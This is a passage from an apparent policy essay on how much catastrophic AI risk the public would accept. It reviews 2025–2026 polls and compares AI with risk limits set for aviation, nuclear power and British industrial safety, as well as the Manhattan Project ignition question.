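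Noetel compares recorded airline deaths with a forecast of AI deaths, and nobody has observed an AI catastrophe. The image of five crashes a day is also misleading, because the harm would not arrive at a steady rate. On the forecasters' lowest figure, there is a 98 percent chance of no catastrophe by 2100 and a 2 percent chance that billions of people die. But Noetel's multiple is in the thousands, so even if the forecasters overestimated the danger a hundredfold, AI would still be 40 times as risky as flying.

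The 94 percent figure is harder to interpret. Noetel estimates that AI would match aviation's safety only if the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 were about 1 in 200,000. Taken literally, the answers mean that nearly everyone in the survey expects a risk that low. Yet half of the respondents did not refuse a risk of 1 in 100 when offered a large benefit, so at least 44 percent of the sample must have given both answers.

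These people's answers may be consistent. A patient can expect a hospital to be as safe as an airline and still agree to an operation with a 1 percent chance of death. The aviation question was about what people expect of AI companies, and some respondents may have had chatbots or driverless cars in mind. The 1 percent question was about the risk they would accept in return for something they want, which is much closer to a risk tolerance. The aviation comparison shows how far AI falls short of the safety people think they are entitled to, but it would be a mistake to treat 1 in 200,000 as the most risk they would accept.

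### Whether AI is moving too fast

Most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly. In February 2026, 63 percent said so and only 2 percent said it was advancing too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In May, a poll by The Economist and YouGov put the share who thought AI was moving too fast at 71 percent, as Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported. Half of voters said the same in a mid-September poll reported in Ashley Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026).

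In late September the polling centre AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from a panel that it recruits at random, so its sample is better than most. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 25 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. Among Democrats, 76 percent were worried, compared with 54 percent of Republicans.

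Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's post and Amodei's call for a slowdown all came between the Pew and AP-NORC polls, but the share who thought AI was moving too fast hardly changed. The polls aren't strictly comparable, because Pew recorded 16 percent as not sure, but the public seems to have been uneasy about the pace well before people inside the companies said so loudly. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found little change since March in the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which was 53 percent.

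### Safety against speed, benefits and China

People can say that AI is moving too fast without considering what they would lose by slowing it down, so some pollsters include a tradeoff in the question. Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for *Politico* between 13 and 15 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 48 percent thought AI was already "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 percent wanted them to continue because advanced AI could bring large benefits. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that 40 percent of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 wanted developers to continue, as did 28 percent of Kamala Harris voters.

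In Quinnipiac's poll at the end of that month, 86 percent of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. But when the pollsters offered four options for the pace of development, only 30 percent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also concluded, from a poll that September, that Americans want to slow AI rather than stop it.

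The share of Americans who want a halt depends heavily on the alternatives offered. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, surveyed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025. Its *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 percent supported an immediate pause until developers proved advanced AI safe. In September 2026 the news site Common Dreams reported a poll by the progressive firm Data for Progress on a proposal from Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

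| Poll | What respondents could choose | Share for a pause or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Whether they agreed with a pause until guardrails exist and a ban on superintelligence | More than two-thirds |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Whether they supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe | 64% |
| Public First, September 2026 | A pause to reduce risks, or more development for its benefits | 48% |
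| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stopping, slowing down or two other options | 30% |

Americans appear to support a halt when asked the question at the top of the table, but not when asked the one at the bottom. Under every wording, few people want to go faster. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, only 5 percent wanted developers to build such systems as quickly as possible.

*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation even when warned that the United States might lose its lead. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, about eight in ten voters favoured careful development and two in ten favoured speed to stay ahead of China.

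These voters may have been weighing safety against national prestige, though, and executives say they face a different choice. A founder who believes that a rival will build AI at a 20 percent risk of catastrophe thinks the danger will remain even if he stops. Someone who says they would accept second place to China has not said what they would do if China's AI were just as likely to kill them. A fairer test of the executives' argument would be to tell respondents that the rival's AI might cause a catastrophe too, and then ask whether American companies should match its pace.

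None of these polls separates how dangerous people think AI is from how much danger they would accept. Public First came closest, because it also asked how large people thought the risk was. Seventeen percent said that advanced AI was "almost certain" to destroy humanity eventually, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate. Since 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk and only 48 percent wanted a pause, at least 15 percent saw such a risk but didn't back a pause. Some may tolerate a large risk, and others may think, like many executives, that a pause wouldn't work.

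The public's caution could come as much from low expectations of AI as from low risk tolerance. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 17 percent of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, while 42 percent expected a negative one. Someone who thinks AI will make life worse even without a catastrophe has a break-even probability of zero and should refuse any risk, however risk-tolerant they are. The Australian question is more informative than the American polls partly because it stated the benefit to every respondent.

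### Superintelligence, and what people who work on AI say

Americans are more wary of superintelligence than of AI in general. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 49.5 percent of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits, and 35.6 percent agreed that, given those benefits, it would be irresponsible not to create it. In late September 2026, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters about superintelligence, which the pollsters defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. Fifty-eight percent opposed companies building it, and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

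The same firm had conducted the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, and Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the results more fully. Thirty percent of adults thought that nobody should ever develop "superhuman" AI. Another third or so would allow it only once it was proven safe and controllable. "Proven safe" does not specify a level of risk, so some respondents may have meant zero risk, which nobody could ever prove, and others about as much confidence as scientists have in a new drug.

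The respondents also rated reasons for building such an AI. Fifty-eight percent considered ending disease, ageing and death a good reason, while 67 percent said the same of solving all major scientific challenges. If Bostrom is right about what people have to gain, a vastly longer life should be the strongest reason by a wide margin. These answers fit Pew's finding that the typical American wanted to live to 90.

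Bryson Gillette's results include a rare comparison of people who work on AI with everyone else. Fifty-two percent of those who said they worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, more than in any other group the firm listed. Support was 39 percent both among technology workers as a whole and among the people who scored lowest on a test of their knowledge of what AI can do. Of the 16 percent of adults who were comfortable with developing superhuman AI under present conditions, two-thirds were men and 22 percent worked in technology.

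This is the most direct survey evidence that people close to the technology are more willing to press ahead than the public is, but it is thin. Few of 2,000 randomly chosen adults work in AI, so the 52 percent probably comes from a small number of people, and hardly any of them can have worked at a frontier company. The AI workers rated each approach separately and most supported slow, heavily regulated development, so some of them must have supported both that and unrestricted development. Like the American polls, the survey gave no probability of catastrophe, so AI workers who wanted unrestricted development may simply have thought the danger was small.

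### Whether people trust those who decide

A person might accept a 1 percent risk if a careful regulator had estimated it, but refuse if the estimate came from a company that stood to profit, because they would doubt the company's figure. Trust in AI companies is low. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3 percent had a lot. Gallup (2026) asked about businesses in general and found that 27 percent of respondents trusted them at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30 to 20 percent. In Noetel's survey, 23 percent of Australians trusted technology companies to ensure that AI was safe.

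About half of the respondents to Public First's poll believed AI leaders who warn of human extinction mean it, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. Many Americans therefore seem to accept Amodei's warning but not want him to decide what to do about it.

Bryson Gillette asked adults who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. They preferred international scientific organisations and national regulators, and ranked AI companies fourth. But the people who knew least about what AI can do ranked the companies first for both expert-level and superhuman AI. In the Australian survey, 74 percent worried more that their government would regulate AI too little than too much, and nine in ten said safeguards such as mandatory testing and independent audits would increase their trust.

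These answers are about who should set the limit on risk, and they are more consistent across polls and countries than any answers about what the limit should be. They support the principle that society should decide how much risk is acceptable, but a regulator acting on them would still have to find a specific limit elsewhere.

### How the question shapes the answer

Many of these surveys come from organisations that want stricter rules. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86 percent of 1,007 likely voters surveyed in June 2026 wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. People have little obvious reason to say no to an off switch, so the result is weak evidence of what they would give up to get one. The campaign group Demand Progress asked whether AI could be "used in ways that are dangerous", and suggested biological or nuclear weapons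 and blackmail as examples. Its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) reports that 63 percent said yes and 17 percent said no. The 17 percent is the more surprising figure, because almost any technology could be used dangerously.

Removing an answer option can change a survey's result as much as including a loaded example. Minderoo's *Safe AI Campaign Research Report* (2026) found that Australians' favourite policy was a balance between safety and innovation. When respondents had to choose between minimal and strict rules without that option, 69 percent chose strict ones. Noetel also used forced choices for some results, including his finding that 72 percent wanted the government to put managing risks ahead of driving innovation.

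The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which belongs to a movement that has long worried about extinction from AI, sponsored the first round of the Australian survey. That is a reason to want the survey's exact wording, but sponsorship can't explain the general pattern, since Fox News, Pew, AP-NORC and Quinnipiac have also found strong support for caution.

Explaining the subject to people can also affect their answers. Bryson Gillette had to describe superhuman AI before asking about it, and its description was fairly balanced. It told respondents that supporters expect enormous benefits, that critics warn of extreme risks, and that many researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. People who have just read this are better informed than the public, so their answers may show what the public would think after a debate rather than what it thinks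 now.

Some respondents seem to have misunderstood the questions. Bryson Gillette asked whether each danger was a good or a bad reason *not* to develop superhuman AI. Sixty-six percent called the possible extinction of humanity a good reason, and 23 percent called it a bad one. The share who called a danger a bad reason was between 20 and 25 percent for every danger on the two lists, from mass unemployment to extinction, which is what one would expect if the same people had misread the "not" each time. A few may have called extinction a bad reason because they thought it too unlikely to matter.

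People think about extinction from AI much less when nobody brings it up. For *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), the think tank Rethink Priorities asked British adults to name the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Nine percent named AI, about as many as named natural disasters, while 58 percent named climate change and 42 percent named nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction. Two years later, Quinnipiac asked Americans directly about AI, and 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that it could threaten human survival. The countries differ, and AI advanced a great deal between the two surveys, but a good part of the difference probably comes from mentioning AI in the question.

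Australian results also vary with wording. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports that 25 percent of 3,543 people surveyed by text message thought AI presented a risk of human extinction within 20 years. In the Queensland team's early 2024 survey, about one in three thought extinction from AI was at least "moderately likely" within 50 years, a stronger claim over a longer period.

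Self-selected audiences can give far more extreme answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, surveyed before it began, put the chance of AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment at 50.5 percent on average. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of about 16 percent. People who attend such an event are probably already worried about AI risk.

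Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States, Australia and Britain. An AI catastrophe would also kill people in poorer countries, who Jones thinks might accept more risk because they have more to gain. Nobody seems to have asked them about the trade-off that Australians were asked to consider.

### Small probabilities and cheap answers

Even a well-worded question may not produce a usable number. Most people have little practice with small probabilities, and someone who answers 50 percent may mean either that the chance is one in two or that they have no idea. In 2023 Rethink Priorities asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction. The mean answer was 26 percent, the median was 15 percent, and the most common was about 1 percent. Any of the three could serve as the public's p(doom), but the choice would greatly change how the public compares with AI developers.

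The median of 15 percent is within Amodei's range. If the public and developers give similar odds but want different things, the disagreement must come from the benefits they expect, the risk they tolerate or what they think stopping would achieve. But the 2023 figures are old and too rough to support much of that argument.

The same difficulty affects the 1 percent question. Some people who refused may have objected to any gamble with humanity, and would have given the same answer at 0.01 percent. Some who accepted may have taken "1 percent" to mean "hardly ever", and would have refused if the researchers had described the risk as 80 million deaths on average (1 percent of everyone alive). Researchers could test this by asking different groups about different risks, from one in a million to one in ten, with the same benefit each time. If refusals rose steadily with the risk, that would suggest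 people were responding to its size, but if about half refused at every level, the answers would not show that 1 percent was anyone's limit.

Respondents also lose nothing by being cautious. A voter who supports a ten-year delay in a survey doesn't give up a medicine or a pay rise, while an executive who delays a model by ten years would lose his company. If people become less cautious when they have something to lose, comparing what the public says with what builders do exaggerates the gap. The comparison could also understate the gap, because someone who casually accepts a 1 percent risk in return for 20 more years of life might feel differently if the danger were real and due next year.

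People who report great fear of AI mostly carry on as usual. In Fox News's poll, 63 percent of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points from two years earlier, and 48 percent used it at least monthly, up six points from June, so at least 11 percent were both worried and regular users. This doesn't make them insincere, since one person who cancels a chatbot subscription has no more effect on the danger than a small investor who sells a few shares.

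Voting is a better way for people to act on such a fear, since a government could slow every company at once. But voters had little basis for choosing between the parties on AI in the November 2026 midterm elections. Labow reports that 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither.

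## Risk limits in aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries

Nearly all the Australians in Noetel's survey expected AI to be at least as safe as flying. Decades ago, regulators had to turn similar expectations into numerical risk limits for aircraft, reactors and chemical plants. These limits show how much risk governments have permitted from useful technologies that could kill people who never agreed to that risk.

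### Aircraft and reactors

American regulations require a catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems, one that would normally destroy the aircraft, to be "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), puts this at about one in a billion per flight hour. The limit is about one in 10 million for a failure that could kill a few people, and one in 100,000 for a failure that only greatly reduces the safety margin.

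The one-in-a-billion figure comes from Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once every million flight hours and that faulty systems caused roughly a tenth of them. They therefore allowed Concorde's systems one such accident in 10 million hours. To avoid adding up every possible fault, they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share, or one failure in a billion hours. The limit is based on the accident rate of the time and a convenient guess. If all hundred failures were as likely as the limit allows, a passenger who flew ten hours a year would have a one-in-a-million yearly chance of dying from one of them.

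Besides setting a numerical limit, the FAA forbids designs in which any single failure could cause a catastrophe, and it rejects a low calculated probability if experience suggests that the failure can happen. These rules work only if the manufacturer judges the severity of a failure correctly. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of the 737 MAX's flight-control software as less than catastrophic and let the software depend on a single sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

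*Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives two main figures for nuclear power. For each year a reactor runs, the chance of severe core damage should be below one in 10,000, and the chance of a large release of radioactive material should be below one in a million. The NRC also wants reactor accidents to add no more than 0.1 percent to nearby residents' risk of dying in an accident.

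These goals followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after which a presidential commission urged the NRC to explain its safety philosophy better. The NRC never defined a "large" release. Its staff stopped trying in 1993, after finding that any definition would make the one-in-a-million goal several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals. The NRC uses the goals to judge its regulations as a whole but has refused to make them licensing requirements, because the estimates are too uncertain.

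Core damage has occurred more often than the goal allows. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five have melted down, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years. The NRC did not regulate Chernobyl or Fukushima, so this record is not a test of its rules.

### The British limits

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has the most general limits. Its 2001 policy document, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, divides risks into three regions.

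| Yearly risk of death for one person | How HSE treats it |
|---|---|
| Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Unacceptable, whatever the benefits, except in unusual cases |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | Tolerable if the company has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

A company in the middle region must keep adding precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth, so staying under the upper limit is not enough. Most industries stay under it easily. In 1999–2000, for example, about one construction worker in 21,000 died at work. HSE calls its figures guidelines, not rigid benchmarks, though companies often base their own targets on them. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, argue that engineers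 use these targets wrongly.

The top region sets an upper limit on risk, whereas under the break-even formula a big enough prize can justify almost any risk. HSE objects to using costs and benefits alone because that method has no such limit. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone works out at about one in 100 a year, which is at least ten times the limit for workers and a hundred times the limit for the public. A risk that size would also roughly double the average person's yearly risk of dying from all causes, which HSE puts at about one in 100, averaged over a lifetime.

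### Why larger disasters must be rarer

HSE's individual limits don't account for how many people a single event could kill. A plant that exposed ten people to a one-in-10,000 risk would look the same as one that exposed a city to it. Regulators therefore also use a frequency and severity curve, which shows, for each number of deaths, how often an event might kill at least that many people. The permitted frequency falls as the number of deaths rises.

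HSE took its point on the curve from Canvey Island, a community on the Thames surrounded by oil and gas installations. Parliament discussed studies of the danger there, and after improvements ministers judged it just tolerable. From this HSE concluded that an accident killing 50 or more people at a single industrial site should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. For other numbers of deaths, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, told inspectors to assume a line on which ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare. Frequency multiplied by deaths then stays constant:

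```
1/5,000 × 50        = 0.01 deaths a year
limit for N deaths  = 0.01/N a year
```

The limit for an event that killed a billion people would be a one in 100 billion chance a year. For an event that killed everyone alive, about 8.2 billion people, it would be one in 820 billion a year.

That figure shouldn't be taken literally, because HSE applied its rule only to major industrial sites and warned that it might not apply even to a burst dam. The rule also sets the same limit whether a technology benefits a town or the whole world. A chemical site at the limit could kill one person a century on average. If it serves a town of 30,000 people, each resident faces a yearly risk of one in 3 million. If the world accepted the same risk per person from AI, the yearly limit on extinction would be one in 3 million instead of one in 820 billion.

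Regulators also choose the slope of the limit line, which sets how much rarer an accident must be as its death toll rises. In 1980 the NRC's advisers proposed counting an accident that killed many people at once as somewhat worse than the same deaths one by one. They raised the number of early deaths to the power 1.2, so 1,000 deaths in one accident counted as about 4,000. Some regulators have wanted a much steeper line, on which an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times as rare. HSE's inspectors were moving away from such extra weights because research had cast doubt on them.

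| Rule borrowed for AI | Highest yearly chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| HSE's limit for one worker | 1 in 1,000 |
| HSE's limit for one member of the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| A thousandth of the ordinary risk of dying, like the NRC's 0.1 percent rule | 1 in 100,000 |
| The chemical site, adjusted for how many people benefit | 1 in 3 million |
| HSE's line for large accidents | 1 in 820 billion |
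| The steeper line | 1 in 130 quintillion |

These limits vary so widely that a regulator would have to decide which industry AI resembles before deriving a limit for AI from them. But none of these rules would permit Hubinger's one in 100. They also count only people alive now, and including later generations would make the limits stricter. HSE thinks society finds some outcomes too extreme to risk "however small the likelihood", and extinction would be an obvious candidate.

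### What people accept and what they put up with

*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) describes two ways of finding out which risks a society prefers. Researchers can survey people or study recorded statistics. The American engineer Chauncey Starr used statistics in 1969. He assumed that societies reach an acceptable balance between risks and benefits by trial and error, and that accident records would reveal it. He estimated the deaths per hour of exposure for activities such as driving, flying, skiing and using electricity, and compared them with what people gained or spent.

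Starr found that people accepted voluntary risks about a thousand times as high as the risks they accepted when others imposed them. Acceptable risk also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit. If that relationship held generally, the acceptable risk from AI would be about a thousand times that of a technology with a tenth of its benefits.

But people may live with a danger because they don't know about it or have no alternative. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested Starr's reading by asking 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The risks respondents perceived had little systematic relation to the benefits, and they considered most of those risks too high. More beneficial activities had higher risks only after respondents adjusted each risk to a level they would accept.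 Starr's statistics had therefore measured the risks society put up with, not necessarily those it found acceptable.

The respondents also rated nine characteristics of each risk, such as whether it was voluntary, how familiar it was and how much people dreaded it. These ratings reduced to two underlying dimensions, which helped predict how much risk respondents would accept for a given benefit. Slovic later called such dimensions dread and the unknown. Some of Starr's thousandfold gap may reflect these dimensions, since the risks people choose, such as skiing, also tend to be familiar.

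Fischhoff's survey of 76 civic activists cannot establish what limit people worldwide would accept. HSE's limit for the public is only ten times stricter than its limit for workers, who chose their jobs and get paid. But an AI catastrophe would be involuntary, unfamiliar and dreaded, so Starr's and Fischhoff's findings suggest that people would set a stricter limit for it than for most other hazards. An employee of an AI company might reasonably accept the workers' limit for himself, but everyone else would share his risk of extinction without having taken the job.

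### The bomb and the atmosphere

The closest historical case is a decision from 1942. That summer Robert Oppenheimer led a group of physicists in Berkeley working out how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, raised the possibility that the explosion's heat could fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air and that the reaction could spread around the planet. Oppenheimer took the worry to Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders.

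Compton gave two accounts of what he decided. In his 1956 memoir, he wrote that he preferred Nazi slavery to any chance of ending mankind, and that the bombs must never be made unless the physicists firmly concluded that they could not explode the air or the sea. The novelist Pearl S. Buck interviewed him and reported in a 1959 article that he would have stopped the project if the chance of such an explosion had been higher than about three in a million, and that the calculations put it slightly lower.

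The number is a novelist's paraphrase of something Compton said 17 years after the event, and it fits badly with what he had written three years earlier. Nobody seems to have found a wartime document that contains it. Hans Bethe, who did the first calculations, later insisted that ignition was impossible, not a matter of probabilities. In a 1946 technical report, Teller and two colleagues found that the burning air would always lose energy faster than it gained it, though they added that further work was highly desirable. Their finding is a safety margin, which can't be converted into a probability.

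The two accounts agree only that Compton thought some chance of ending the world would have been a reason to stop, even in a race against Hitler. Three in a million should therefore not be treated as the risk the Manhattan Project accepted. Even if the figure had been real, it would have been loose by peacetime standards, because it amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths among the 2.3 billion people alive in 1942. HSE accepts that what people tolerate may differ in peace and war.

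The physicists could calculate the answer to Teller's question, but no one can calculate whether a superintelligence would obey. Calculations can also be wrong. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the ingredients. When the estimated risk is as low as three in a million, the chance of a mistake in the calculation may well be higher.

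### Whether such limits suit AI

Engineers can test a valve until it breaks and combine the failure rates of thousands of parts to estimate a system's risk. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that assessors cannot divide an AI model into such parts, and that a model might fail in ways nobody had listed. There is also little data on past failures. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest estimating risks in broad bands, each covering about a factor of ten. Even older industries quantify only some risks. The FAA applies probabilities only to hazards it can control statistically, and for complex software it looks at how carefully the manufacturer developed and checked the code.

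No regulator could confirm that an AI meets a risk limit of one in a million. But a regulator could use broad risk bands to reject a system whose own developers put the risk of catastrophe at one in ten, provided the regulator believed the estimate. It would be harder to deal with a developer who says the risk is close to zero, because the method of estimating risk gives no reliable way to prove the developer wrong.

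Another objection is that officials, not the public, chose these limits. HSE's figures go back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Its inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and according to HSE he thought that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". HSE does consult people, and they sometimes want more protection than the limits require. After four teenagers died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for adventure centres, although the historical risk of death was low. Officials have at least had to publish and defend their limits, which AI companies have not done.

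Strict limits can also kill people. In *The Social Mismanagement of Risk*, Linnerooth-Buyer asks whether officials overreact to unlikely but frightening dangers, such as nuclear power, and do too little about ordinary ones. The NRC's advisers estimated in 1980 that pollution from a coal plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, a little over a year's output from a large reactor. Their goal for a nuclear plant was fewer than two cancer deaths for the same output. Each year that a coal plant ran in place of such a reactor could therefore have caused between eight and nearly 200 additional deaths.

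The NRC's numerical goals probably weren't what held nuclear power back. American utilities had stopped ordering reactors by the end of the 1970s, and the NRC didn't adopt the goals until 1986. Rising costs, public opposition and detailed construction rules probably did more. The argument that delaying a technology can cause deaths still applies to AI, and it is Bostrom's reason for not waiting too long for the cures AI could bring. But the comparison with nuclear power and coal fails in the worst case, because humanity would survive a reactor accident and might not survive an AI catastrophe.

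Governments have lived with the risk of nuclear war since the 1940s. John F. Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If the yearly chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent for the past 80 years, the world would have had a 45 percent chance of avoiding one. In that case, a 1 percent yearly risk from AI would be similar to a risk governments have already lived with.

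Treating the risk of nuclear war as one the public consented to repeats Starr's mistake. No government asked its people to accept a 1 percent annual risk, and each nuclear state keeps its weapons largely because its rivals keep theirs. Most nuclear wars would also leave survivors. The precedent suggests that states can run an enormous risk for decades without anyone choosing it, which is a reason to set a limit for AI before its risk becomes as hard to remove.

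### Proposals for AI

Experts agree more about having a limit than about how to set one. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from the OECD, Oxford and GovAI, reports the views of 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society, who rated 98 statements in the autumn of 2024 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

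| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies may play down risks to stay below a limit | 1.44 |
| There should be a level above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Reliable methods for estimating the risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| Limits from other industries may not apply to AI | 0.82 |
| Limits from other industries should help to set AI's | 0.61 |
| The risks people take in everyday life should help to set them | −0.02 |
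| Exceeding a limit should lead to a strict rule, such as a ban on release | 0.00 |
| AI companies alone should set the limits | −1.43 |

Starr's approach, in the sixth row, had the least support of the four ways of setting a limit that the experts considered. The zero for a strict rule matters more. Most experts wanted a level of unacceptable risk, but as a group they would not commit to banning a system that exceeded it, mainly because they distrusted the estimates. Without a ban, the limit would work more like a warning than like HSE's top region. The survey may also overstate support for thresholds, because it never asked whether they were a good idea.

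In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) sketch a system in which developers would model how their AI could cause harm and how likely each path is. Independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with preset limits before allowing release. The paper leaves the values of those limits to policymakers. It compares five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and concludes that all five combine probabilities with firm guarantees against the worst events. The FAA, for example, bans aircraft designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic. AI developers cannot yet offer such guarantees, because the inner workings of their systems come from training rather than design.

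No country appears to have written a maximum probability of AI catastrophe into law by December 2026. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold based on computing power, with extra duties for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, whatever their chance of causing a disaster. Schuett's experts widely agreed that computing power alone should not decide whether a risk is unacceptable. California's 2025 law on frontier AI comes closer to HSE's rule, since it defines a catastrophe partly as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. But it doesn't limit how often such an incident may happen, whereas HSE limits how often an industrial site may kill 50 people.
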